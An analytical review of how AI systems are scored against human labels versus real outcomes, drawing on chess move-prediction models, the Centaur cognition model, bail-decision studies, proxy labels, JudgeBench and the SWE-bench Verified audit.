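Ying and colleagues found that ordinary people often disagree with the official answers in some benchmarks. One item in their study asked whether the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was supportive. The official answer was "unsupportive", but participants rated the sentence 69 on average, on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

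For benchmarks meant to show whether a system is human-like, Ying and colleagues recommend collecting more human responses and using those as the labels, because the official answers don't reflect how most people respond. A critic could instead cite such results as proof that human labels are unreliable. But defenders of human labels rely on agreement among people, and nobody has shown that agreement for a key written by one curator. Their position supports replacing that key with the answers of a proper panel.

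Omar and colleagues add that human labels serve two purposes. Training or comparing models usually requires one target per item, so evaluators want what the annotators have in common. Other researchers study the disagreement itself. A model can pass the main test while disagreeing with a minority of the annotators, so for studies of disagreement, Omar and colleagues propose running the test separately within each group, such as people of the same age or background. They also advise against using the main test when human agreement is below 0.2, because there is little common signal to preserve.

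### The price of a human standard

A test based on agreement could still give a judge a lower score for being better than people. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge under their test for categorical labels always gives the majority answer. Such a judge scores 1 on their measure for ranking judges, the average of $\rho_f$ over all annotators.

With the three independent raters from the earlier example, the majority-copying judge is right on 89.6% of items. A judge that is right on every item loses to an absent annotator only when all three annotators are wrong, which happens on $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$ of items, so it scores 0.992. The measure ranks the two judges in the wrong order, but the difference is tiny, and the better judge passes the test easily. An evaluator can therefore use the human standard here with little error to decide whether a model can replace an annotator,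 but would pick the wrong judge when choosing between two very good ones.

The penalty for a correct judge is this small because the raters err independently, so all three are rarely wrong on the same item. If they tend to make the same mistakes, a correct judge is penalized on more items, and adding raters who share those mistakes will not help.

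## The case for predicting people as a skill of its own

An evaluator who wants to know what people will choose has no reason to penalize a system for sharing their mistakes. A chess coach needs to know which blunders a beginner is likely to make, and a lawyer may want to know which defendants a judge will release on bail, whether or not the judge ought to. On this view, the system should be scored against the person's actual choice, and a high score misleads only when someone reports it as a measure of something else, such as good play or sound judgement.

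Chess is a good place to examine this view because researchers can measure both quantities. Websites have recorded billions of human games, and engines much stronger than any person can estimate how good each move was.

### Maia and move matching

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, introduced Maia, a chess model based on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself. Maia uses the same type of neural network as AlphaZero, but it learns to predict the move a person made next instead of the best move. They sorted games from the website Lichess into nine bands by the players' rating, from 1100 to 1900 (the average Lichess rating was 1525), and trained a separate Maia on 12 million games from each band. That many games is enough for Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, to go from random moves to superhuman play.

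The measure, *move-matching accuracy*, is the percent agreement between the system's first choice and the player's actual move in positions from real games. The test used about 500,000 positions per band. It left out the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. A position offers more than 30 moves on average, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a study of mixed chess teams, so random guessing would match only a few per cent of moves.

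At its best, Maia matched human players' moves 52.9% of the time, compared with 46.0% for Leela and 41.1% for Stockfish, then the computer world champion. Yet Stockfish is the strongest player of the three and Maia the weakest. Stockfish and Leela are superhuman, while Maia scored only 12.5% against players rated above 2400 in online games reported in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024).

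Weakening an engine does not make it a better predictor of weak players. Limiting how far Stockfish looks ahead makes it easier to beat, but every limited version still matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak ones. The strongest version was the best predictor at almost every human level. Each Maia model, in contrast, best predicted players rated near those it had learned from.

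One design choice showed that playing well and predicting human moves can conflict. Much of AlphaZero's strength comes from search, the exploration of possible continuations before choosing a move. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a little search to Maia, the rate at which its moves matched human players' moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

### Why strength and matching still go together

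The chess engine Leela never learned from human games, yet its stronger versions match human moves more often. The best match rates of five versions, from weakest to strongest, were 26.3%, 31.4%, 37.1%, 40.2% and 46.0%. Ranking these five by match rate would therefore also rank them by strength. This would no longer hold if Maia were added, because the Maia trained on games by players rated around 1100 reached 50.8%, although it is a weaker player than the strongest Leela.

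Good moves are easier to predict than bad ones. In some positions there is only one good move, often an obvious one such as recapturing a piece, and both the person and the engine find it. Mistakes are harder to predict because there are usually many possible ones. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that all the models matched the person's move more often when the best move was clearly better than the second best, and that match rates tended to rise with the quality of the move played. A strong engine can therefore score well where people play well, even if it has learned nothing about them.

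Later figures show the same pattern across players. In *Matilda* (2026), match rates for Maia-3, a recent successor to Maia, rise from 52.1% for players rated 900–1200 to 61.2% for those rated 2500–2800, then drop to 58.0% above 2800.

Maia predicted people's blunders better than Leela did, but it also predicted their good moves better, and by a similar margin in easy and hard positions. Its lead therefore doesn't come only from sharing people's errors. Many positions have several good moves, so a person and an engine can choose different ones without either being wrong. Predicting which one people prefer raises a system's agreement with them without making it play better or worse.

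### Allie and its successors

Zhang and colleagues trained a larger model, Allie, on 91 million Lichess games. It takes the whole sequence of moves and both players' ratings as input, and also predicts how long a person would think and when they would resign. They then let people play against several versions online. In this comparison, Maia always used the model closest to the players' rating.

| System | Human moves matched | Performance rating against 2500-rated players |
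|---|---|---|
| Maia | 51.6% | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 55.7% | 2136 |
| Allie with fixed search | 55.9% | 2318 |
| Allie with adaptive search | 55.9% | 2528 |

Allie without search matched human moves four percentage points more often than Maia but was no stronger against these opponents. Adding adaptive search, which looks further ahead in positions where a person would think for longer, raised Allie's rating by 392 points but barely raised its match rate. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 392 points higher should score about 90% against the weaker player. Anyone choosing between these systems by move matching would have missed nearly all of the difference in strength.

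However, the match rates cover players of all levels, while the ratings in the last column cover only strong opponents. Adaptive search did improve matching for players rated 2300 and above, who presumably look ahead more, so a match rate computed only on experts would have been a somewhat better guide to strength at that level.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) raised the match rate on Allie's test positions to 57.1% with Maia-3, which has less than a quarter of Allie's parameters. They also put the same network design into Leela, where it added more than 100 rating points and helped Leela beat Stockfish in tournaments. One design can therefore serve both to predict human moves and to play well, but each goal took separate training, on human moves for Maia-3 and on the engine's own games for Leela.

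Match rates from different papers are hard to compare. *Otter* (2026) reports 55.23%, against 53.25% for Maia-2, but the Maia-2 figure comes from Maia-2's own paper, which used different positions. On Allie's test set, Maia-2 scored 52.0%.

### What a predictor is good for

The usefulness of prediction is clearest with individual players. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained Maia further on the games of one person at a time, which raised the match rate for that person by more than 4 points on average. Given one player's moves from 100 games, the models could identify the player among 400 candidates 98% of the time. They could also identify players from their mistakes alone. That information would help a coach decide what to teach, but it isn't included in a score for playing strength.

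Move matching has limits even as a measure of human likeness. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports that further training on individual players raised Maia-2's mean accuracy by only 0.5%, and describes move accuracy as a limited way to evaluate agents meant to reproduce a style.

### How a copy can outplay the people it copies

A model trained only to predict people can play better than they do. Zhang and colleagues cite *Transcendence* (2024), by Edwin Zhang and others, in which a model trained on human games played better than the people in those games when its *sampling temperature* was low. Temperature controls how the model uses its predicted probabilities to choose a move. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as it predicts people would, and near 0 it almost always plays the most likely move.

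Suppose that in some position 40% of weak players find the best move and the other 60% are spread evenly over six bad ones. A model that has learned these frequencies exactly finds the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1, as the players do, and practically every time near 0. The low temperature acts as a vote among the players, and their scattered mistakes cancel out. (Models of clinicians that beat the clinicians they were fitted to are an older case of a copy doing better than the original.)

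The low temperature also raises agreement. Always playing the likeliest move matches the player's move 40% of the time, but a move drawn at temperature 1 matches only $0.4^2 + 6 \times 0.1^2 = 22\%$ of the time. *UniMaia* (2026), another chess model, is scored both ways. Its "top-move accuracy" corresponds to the 40%, and its "expected accuracy", the probability given to the human's move, to the 22%. So in this position, the setting that matches weak players' moves most often also produces far better play than theirs.

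Always picking the players' most common move fails when many of them make the same mistake. If 50% fall into a trap and 30% see through it, a model at low temperature falls into it every time and does worse than the players. The quality of the most common move also limits how strong a model that imitates players can become. Against 2500-rated opponents, always choosing the most likely move raised Allie's performance from 2136 to 2260. That version still fell well short of the 2500-rated players it was instructed to imitate, and it lost 75% of its games against players above 2400.

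### Centaur and the claims made for it

Centaur, the language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, applies the same idea outside games. In the 2025 *Nature* version of the work, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. It predicted the behaviour of new participants better than specialised cognitive models did in all but one of the experiments compared.

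They also tested it on experiments that differed from the training data. The figures are average negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better:

| What was new | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story around a familiar task | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A third option in a two-option task | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

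The first two results are good evidence that Centaur learned more than the wording of particular experiments. The third is weaker evidence. With natural logarithms, a score of 1.65 means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 19% to the response the person chose, compared with about 15% for Llama. The extra training helped, but it did not make people's answers to reasoning questions easy to predict.

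Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, note that the preprint called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition and that the published paper toned this down. The press release from Binz's institute was titled *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, a different claim that also went beyond what the paper measured. Most of the criticism is about this step from predicting people's choices to thinking like them.

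### Predicting the next choice without doing the task

Centaur usually predicts each choice after seeing the person's earlier ones. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can make prediction too easy. In a *reversal learning* task, people choose repeatedly between two options. The first pays off 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the odds swap without warning.

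Suppose the swap comes after 50 of 100 trials, and a person notices after five more and switches for good. A model that always predicts "the same as last time" gets 98 of the 99 choices after the first right. If it played the task itself, it would repeat its first choice on every trial and be paid on about 50, no more than someone choosing at random. The person would expect to be paid on 77. Real participants switch more often, so the match rate would be lower, but the example still shows how a model can predict well by copying a competent person's earlier choices, even if it would do poorly on the task itself.

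Namazova and colleagues therefore also ran Centaur alone, feeding its own choices back to it. On the reversal task, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but it adapted less well to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. The choices that both models predicted came from a simple learning model, not from people, so the comparison is less direct. Namazova and colleagues did use human data for the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which requires people to work out a hidden sorting rule that changes without notice. Centaur had not trained on this test, and it made substantially more errors than people did. A specialised model also predicted people's choices better than Centaur did.

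The two teams reached different conclusions about the *horizon task*, which tests whether people explore more when they have more choices left (a longer horizon). Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play alone, and found that it earned about as much as people (54.1 points compared with 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found no human-like difference between long and short horizons. Their choice of statistics explains part of the conflict, since a system can match people's total score with a different pattern of choices. But both teams were testing whether Centaur explores as people do, and that remains in dispute.

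Critics have also objected that Centaur outperformed people, which is an error in a system meant to simulate them. O'Grady (2025), reporting on the debate in *Science*, describes complaints that it could recall too many digits and respond faster than any person could.

### Prediction without understanding

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needs to know what the task is. They took the four tasks on which it fitted people best and changed its input in three ways:

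- They removed the instructions but left the record of what happened on each trial.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time.
- They removed everything except the participant's sequence of choices.

Centaur still predicted people better than the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it was given only the sequence of choices. The researchers conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate responses, and doesn't truly understand the instructions. Xie and Zhu had already made a related argument in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, after removing crucial information from the instructions.

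Defenders of prediction can accept most of this. People's earlier choices carry information about their next ones, and a predictor should use it. The participants had never seen the instruction to answer "J", so following it would have made Centaur's predictions worse. Centaur also did better with the original text than in any of the altered conditions, so it was using some of the information in the text. The results count against the claim that good prediction shows understanding, but they do not change Centaur's prediction scores.

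Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a machine with human-level behaviour has the mechanism that produces that behaviour in humans. They gave other language models information about one of Centaur's central tasks, without training them on it, and some of them fitted human choices about as well as Centaur did. If quite different systems reach a similar fit, we can't tell from the fit which of them works as people do.

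Orr and colleagues object to the method itself. A theory of memory rules out some patterns, such as memories becoming easier to recall over time. They argue that the method behind Centaur could fit data with that pattern just as well as it fits real data, so its success explains little about why people behave as they do. Centaur predicted people better than it predicted an artificial agent, but this doesn't answer the objection. That result comes from a model already trained on people, so it doesn't show what the same training could have fitted.

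### Testing the process

Two of Centaur's creators, Milena Rmus and Thomas Griffiths, have since helped to test how human its behaviour is beyond single choices. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short tasks to people and to three AI agents based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They kept 97 human participants and ran each agent 50 times. They recorded each participant's final score and features of how they worked, such as whether they repeated a choice after a win or changed it after a loss. Three of the four researchers, including Rmus, work at Proof of Human, a company that, judging by its name, may have an interest in telling people from machines.

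On 13 of the tasks, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's. A classifier using only these scores did barely better than chance at telling agents from people, averaging 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the process features, it reached 0.88.

Centaur accepts only text, so it could be tested on just three tasks, including card sorting. Its average distance from people on the process features was 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 1.07 to 1.65 for the three agents. A second classifier labelled 44% of Centaur's runs as human, compared with at most 20% of the agents' runs. Training on human choices therefore seems to make a model's process more human-like, as well as its choices. The 44% may overstate how human-like Centaur's runs are, because the classifier was trained to recognise the other agents but not Centaur.

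Rmus and colleagues then trained other models to match the process features directly. The classifier labelled an average of 66% of these models' runs as human on the task and features used in training, but only 20% on a different task. The features also describe only behaviour, so a model that matched all of them would simulate a participant better but could still produce those patterns by a mechanism that no person uses.

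## The case for scoring outcomes instead of agreement

A city choosing software to advise its judges on bail needs to know which defendants will return to court, not which ones a judge would release. Some researchers therefore argue that when a task has an outcome, evaluators should score competence against that outcome and not treat human choices as the correct answers.

Bail decisions provide some of the best evidence for this position. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018) compared judges in New York City with a model trained on what defendants did after release.

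### Judges and defendants in New York

Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the person outright, demand money as bail or refuse release, but Kleinberg and colleagues treat this as one choice between release and detention. New York law asks judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court, so the decision has a criterion that researchers can check later. (The study uses "crime" as shorthand for whatever the law asks judges to predict. Its main New York figures on reducing crime therefore refer to missed court dates.)

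Kleinberg and colleagues had records of 758,027 bail decisions from 2008 to 2013 and set 203,338 aside for a final test. In the remaining cases, judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a model on released defendants and used it to estimate how likely each defendant in a separate set of 110,938 cases was to miss court. The model adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Its inputs were the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including earlier missed court dates, but not race.

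Judges released more than 90% of the defendants with low predicted risk. Their decisions differed most from the model's predictions for the riskiest 1%, whose predicted risk was 62.6%. Judges released almost half of this group, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

This could mean that judges misjudge risk, or that they recognize the risk but think it doesn't justify jail. Kleinberg and colleagues could separate these explanations because judges differ in leniency but see similar cases. Within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, which judge hears a case has little to do with who the defendant is. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If both groups ranked defendants correctly and differed only in how much risk they accepted, the stricter group's extra detentions would all have come from the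 riskiest 12.0% of defendants. Only 33.2% of them did, and the rest came from all levels of risk, so these judges jailed many low-risk people while releasing riskier ones.

The stricter judges had some sense of who was risky. If they had chosen at random among the people whom the lenient judges released, about 8% of the extra detentions would have come from the riskiest group, and the actual share was higher. But their choices prevented few more missed court dates than random detention would have.

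### A model of the judges

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions. It used information about the cases but no data on who missed court. They then started from the people whom the most lenient judges had released and detained those whom judges were most likely to have jailed, according to this model. The table compares this "predicted judge" with the other ways of choosing whom to detain:

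| Basis for the extra detentions | Fall in missed court dates from detaining 6.6 points more | Extra detention needed for a 9.9% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | about 8% | about 8.2 points |
| Second most lenient fifth of judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| Predicted judge | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| Model trained on outcomes | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

The first row is simple arithmetic, since detaining 6.6 of every 82.9 released people at random prevents about 8% of the missed court dates. The other rows come from the study.

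The predicted judge did better than the real judges, probably because it left out the noise in their individual decisions, but it prevented far fewer missed court dates than the model trained on outcomes. These two models are real counterparts of the mimic and the solver. The predicted judge would very probably still score higher than the other model on agreement with judges, because it learned to match their decisions.

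A model trained on an outcome can be expected to predict that outcome better, but the size of the gap matters here because the judges being copied were professionals who saw things the model could not, such as the defendant's demeanour. They also had a recommendation from a six-item checklist. An evaluator who used their decisions as the answer key would have missed an available improvement and given a lower score to the model that provided it.

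### Outcomes that nobody observes

The data include a judge's decision for every defendant, but only released defendants can miss a court date. The judges being evaluated therefore determine which defendants have outcomes to score. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the *selective labels* problem.

The missing outcomes can make a model look better than it is. Suppose 100 young defendants have identical records, and 30 of them have gang tattoos, which judges can see but the files don't include. Judges jail these 30 and release the other 70, of whom 10% miss court. A model trained on the released defendants will put the risk at 10% for all 100, and it will seem that the judges jailed 30 people for no reason. If 60% of those 30 would have missed court, the true risk for all 100 is 25%.

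Comparing lenient judges with stricter ones avoids most of this problem. The model chooses whom to detain only from among people the lenient judges released, so their outcomes are on record. The lenient judges might still have been unusually good at spotting safe defendants from information outside the files, and the model's results would then partly reflect their skill. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this by training a model only on people the lenient judges had released. If those judges had such a skill, the model would have underestimated the risk of defendants released by stricter judges, but its predictions for them were about right.

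Letting the model decide every case is harder to evaluate, because it would release some people whom judges jailed, and no one knows whether they would have appeared in court. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that they would have missed court as often as similar defendants whom judges released. On this assumption, the model could reduce missed court dates by 24.7% without detaining more people, or lower the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4% without increasing missed court dates.

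They then made the assumption least favourable to the model, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. The gains fell to about 14% fewer missed court dates or 19% fewer people in jail, which is strong evidence that the improvement doesn't depend on how they estimated the missing outcomes. All these figures come from simulations in which judges always follow the model, so they indicate what is possible, and a real programme could do better or worse.

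The finding also holds outside New York. Kleinberg and colleagues used national data on 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties. Most of these counties also ask judges to consider public safety, and the study counted re-arrests as well as missed court dates. At the judges' release rate, the model would have reduced the total by 18.8%. Following predictions of the judges' decisions again gave better results than the judges' actual decisions.

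The usual test of a predictive model, its AUC, could not have produced these results. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who missed court than to one who appeared, so guessing would score 0.5. The New York model scored 0.707 on the released defendants. But whether a model can improve judges' decisions also depends on how good those decisions already are. Even a model with a very high AUC couldn't help judges who already ranked defendants perfectly, while a weak model could help judges who released people at random. Scoring against outcomes therefore requires comparing the system with people on the same cases, as well as measuring its accuracy.

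### What else judges may want

A model can beat judges at preventing missed court dates and still make worse decisions, if the judges also have other aims. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *omitted payoff bias*. They tested for it wherever they had data:

- **Other offences.** Judges may worry about public safety even though New York law doesn't ask them to. Detaining people by their risk of missing court, at the judges' own release rate, also reduced re-arrests by 11.1% and re-arrests for violent crime by 15%.
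- **Race.** The Black and Hispanic share of the jail population would rise slightly, from 88.9% to 90.1%. When the researchers capped the number of detainees from each group at the judges' own figures, the model kept almost all of its advantage.
- **Jail space.** A judge may release risky people because the jail is full. Holding the model to the city's actual release rate in each three-month period made little difference.

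The data did not include employment or family circumstances, which some judges may consider for their own sake. To address this, Kleinberg and colleagues rely on a 1981 experiment in which 16 Philadelphia judges handled 1,920 cases. Half of the judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on statistical predictions, and their decisions matched the recommendations much more often than the other judges' did. Kleinberg and colleagues reason that judges who were already achieving their aims would have ignored the advice. This is weak evidence, because a judge might defer to official guidelines even when they leave out something the judge cares about.

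Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because the aims omitted from the model are few and narrow. When judges sentence someone, they also weigh deterrence, retribution and remorse. The researchers write that it would be foolish to infer that a model could improve on those sentences just because it predicts reoffending better. Their result is therefore a good argument for scoring outcomes when a task has one main aim stated in advance, but a much weaker one when experts balance several aims and the data record only one.

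### When the recorded outcome is a proxy

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, explain in general terms how recorded outcomes can mislead. They separate the *target*, which decision-makers care about, from the *proxy label*, which is in the data. For example, a hospital may care about medical need but have data only on the cost of care. Building a model to support decisions therefore involves both a measurement model, which is an assumption about how the label relates to the target, and a prediction model, which predicts the label. Researchers can test the predictions on new data, but they can't test the measurement assumption that way because nobody has recorded the target.

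Guerdan and colleagues identify five sources of error in proxy labels:

- **Measurement error:** the label differs systematically from the target, as when a court uses re-arrest to measure reoffending.
- **Intervention effects:** the decision changes the outcome. A patient who recovers because of early treatment looks in the data like someone who was never at risk.
- **Selective labels:** the outcome is visible only after some decisions.
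- **Selection bias:** past decisions favoured some groups, so the data contain too many outcomes from them and too few from others.
- **Confounding:** something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome.

When a decision cannot affect the answer, as in counting the objects in a picture, measurement error is the only remaining problem. Most AI benchmarks are like this. A model's answer to a mathematics question, for example, doesn't change the solution. Outcome keys are therefore safer for benchmarks than for bail decisions, but measurement error alone can still reverse a ranking, as the human's mistakes did for the solver and the mimic.

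Guerdan and colleagues recommend training a model on one label and testing it on others that should reflect the same target, much as the bail study did with re-arrests. They also recommend an "Oracle Test" from earlier work on child welfare, in which designers look for problems with the label itself by imagining a model that predicts it perfectly and asking what would still worry them.

Expert decisions can help with such problems if the experts considered something the label leaves out. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) examines a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. The county gives them a model's estimate of the probability that an investigation will end with the child's removal from the home.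 But the workers are trying to find children at risk, many of whom need help that doesn't involve separating the family. A model that predicted removals perfectly could give these children a low priority.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' decisions as labels only where the experts are consistent. Each case in their data has a decision from just one expert, so they infer consistency from a model trained to predict the decisions. They find the cases where the model predicts a decision with near certainty, then check that this certainty doesn't come from only one or a few experts. They use the expert's decision as the label in cases that pass and the observed outcome in all others. This can also fill gaps left by selective labels. If every expert would decline to investigate a certain kind of report, no outcome will ever be recorded for it, and their shared decision is the only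 information available.

They tested the method on emergency-room data with 20 simulated experts. In the simulation, a patient needs priority care if they will be admitted to hospital, are over 65 or are in severe pain, but the recorded outcome is only hospital admission. The figures are AUCs for finding the patients who really need priority:

| What the simulated experts get wrong | Trained on outcomes | Trained on experts | Combined labels |
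|---|---|---|---|
| They turn away 72% of younger, pain-free patients who will be admitted | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| They turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| They turn away all women | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

In the first row, a model trained to copy the experts does worse than guessing, yet a selected part of their decisions improves the model trained on outcomes. In the last row, the experts are consistent because they share a prejudice, and a model that learns from it does much worse than one that ignores them. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that it's impossible to tell from records of decisions whether consistent experts are right or share a mistake, so someone who knows the field has to judge.

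The simulations also assume that the experts are nearly always right about older patients and those in pain, the patients the outcome label misses. They show that the method works under this condition, but not how often real experts meet it. On the real hotline data, De-Arteaga and colleagues report that call workers recognised high-risk cases that the removal label missed, and that the method was significantly more precise on those cases.

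Supporters of outcome scoring can accept this use of expert decisions, because the method adds them to the answer key only when there is reason to think they are closer to the criterion than the recorded outcome is. Otherwise, it uses the recorded outcome.

### Scoring AI judges by correct answers

The same argument applies to AI judges, which evaluators usually validate by their agreement with people. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang et al., 2024) argues that this agreement is unreliable as a measure on hard questions. Crowd workers with little time can't reliably check a long proof or a piece of code, and may prefer the longer or more plausible answer. An AI judge with the same preference would score well on agreement.

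Tan and colleagues want judges to consider first whether a response follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then whether its style suits people's taste. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is a better response than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't address the question. But when both responses address the question, a correct one should always beat a more attractive wrong one.

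Their benchmark, JudgeBench, contains pairs of responses in which one is correct and the other is not. They built it in three steps:

1. They took difficult questions with known answers, including university-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems.
2. They had GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, answer each question several times and checked every response against the known answer.
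3. They kept only questions that the model had sometimes answered correctly and sometimes not, and paired a right response with a wrong one.

Both responses in each pair come from the same model, so a judge can't rely on differences in style between models or favour its own writing over another model's. Of the 350 pairs, 154 test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding.

Each judge compares every pair of responses twice, with the order reversed the second time. It gets credit if it picks the correct response both times, or if it picks it once and declares a tie the other time. A judge that always picks the first response therefore scores zero, and one that picks at random each time scores about 25%.

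In 2024, many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than random guessing. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of the field, reports scores of 59–64% for reward models, which are models trained to score responses, usually from human preferences. If "guessing" means 50%, the comparison is a little harsh, because a judge that gives inconsistent answers when unsure would score below 50% on the pairs it can't decide. Tan and colleagues also warn that the benchmark may be harder for GPT-4o than for other models, because GPT-4o wrote the responses and the questions were ones it had trouble answering consistently.

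These scores are for models from 2024 and don't show how well current models judge. The benchmark is still in use. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) used it to test a method that has judges compare responses on separate criteria. The paper used the 350 pairs written by GPT models and 270 written by Claude models, which helps to check whether a result depends on one model's style.

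Other benchmarks also replace human preference with a fixed answer. LLMBar, from 2023, pairs a response that follows an instruction with one that doesn't. Such benchmarks can include only questions with known answers. A judge that finds errors in mathematics may still be poor at deciding which reply would best support a distressed teenager, and JudgeBench can't test that ability.

Even on checkable questions, the answer key contained errors. Tan and colleagues' automatic checker had marked some correct solutions wrong because of minor formatting differences, so a judge could have matched the key by noticing the formatting, without checking the reasoning. They had a second model verify each solution and removed the responses on which it disagreed with the checker.

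### When the tests are wrong

Defenders of human agreement can reply that outcome keys also contain mistakes, and that an automatic test can make them harder to notice because it looks objective. A good example from software engineering is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem description and the project's code, and writes a change without seeing the tests. It succeeds only if all the tests pass. Engineers had already reviewed 1,699 candidate problems to remove faulty ones, with three people checking each problem.

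In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

- For 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. In one case, they looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions.
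- For 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single fault, while the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These percentages come from problems that a strong model often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Still, 59.4% of the 138 problems is 82, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every problem as described, but couldn't guess the hidden requirements, might therefore score only about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

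OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test for its models' failures, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page reporting the research organisation's own runs of the benchmark, also carries the label "Flawed".

The narrow tests partly scored agreement instead of outcomes, because a model could write working code and still fail for not making the same choices as the programmer who wrote the original fix. The problems and their fixes were also public, so models could have seen them in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem description left out, and the software version that had introduced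 it. On problems like these, a model that remembers the original fix can score higher than one that works out its own solution.

Tests can also be too lenient. Code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain or fit badly with the rest of a project, and the project's maintainers may refuse to merge it into the official version. Their decision may be a stricter standard than tests for judging whether code is ready to use. Part of OpenAI's response was to return to human graders. It recommends SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark with automatic tests, where it found less evidence of memorised solutions. But it also points to its GDPval benchmark, for which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results as a whole.

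The audit itself depended on human judgement, since engineers had to decide whether a correct solution could fail a test. This differs from labelling which of two answers they preferred, because anyone can check the engineers' decision by writing a solution and running it against the test.

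## The case for treating agreement as evidence to be corrected

Human labels, automatic tests and recorded outcomes all contain mistakes. Some researchers therefore treat agreement with people as evidence with a known kind of error, and try to work out what a given level of agreement implies about a system's competence. The answer depends on how often the human is right and whether the system and the human make mistakes on the same items.

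### What agreement alone implies

Suppose each item has two options. An evaluator knows the agreement rate $a$ and the human's accuracy $h$, but not which of the system's answers are right. Let $x$ be the share of items that both got right. The other three cells follow from it:

| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | $x$ | $1 - a - h + x$ |
| System wrong | $h - x$ | $a - x$ |

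The system's accuracy $c$ is the sum of the top row, $1 - a - h + 2x$, so $x$ is the only unknown. No cell can be negative. This means that $x$ is at least 0 and at least $a + h - 1$, and that it is at most $a$ and at most $h$. Putting these extremes into the sum gives

$$|a + h - 1| \;\le\; c \;\le\; 1 - |a - h|$$

If the human is right on 80% of items, the mimic ($a$ = 0.90) must have an accuracy between 70% and 90%, and the solver ($a$ = 0.77) between 57% and 97%. Their true accuracies, 74% and 95%, lie inside these ranges, but the ranges overlap too much to rank the two systems by agreement alone. More items of the same kind wouldn't narrow the ranges, because they don't come from sampling error.

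Any agreement beyond the human's accuracy must be shared error, so the cell where both are wrong is at least $a - h$. For the mimic, this minimum is 10 items in 100, and the actual number is 18.

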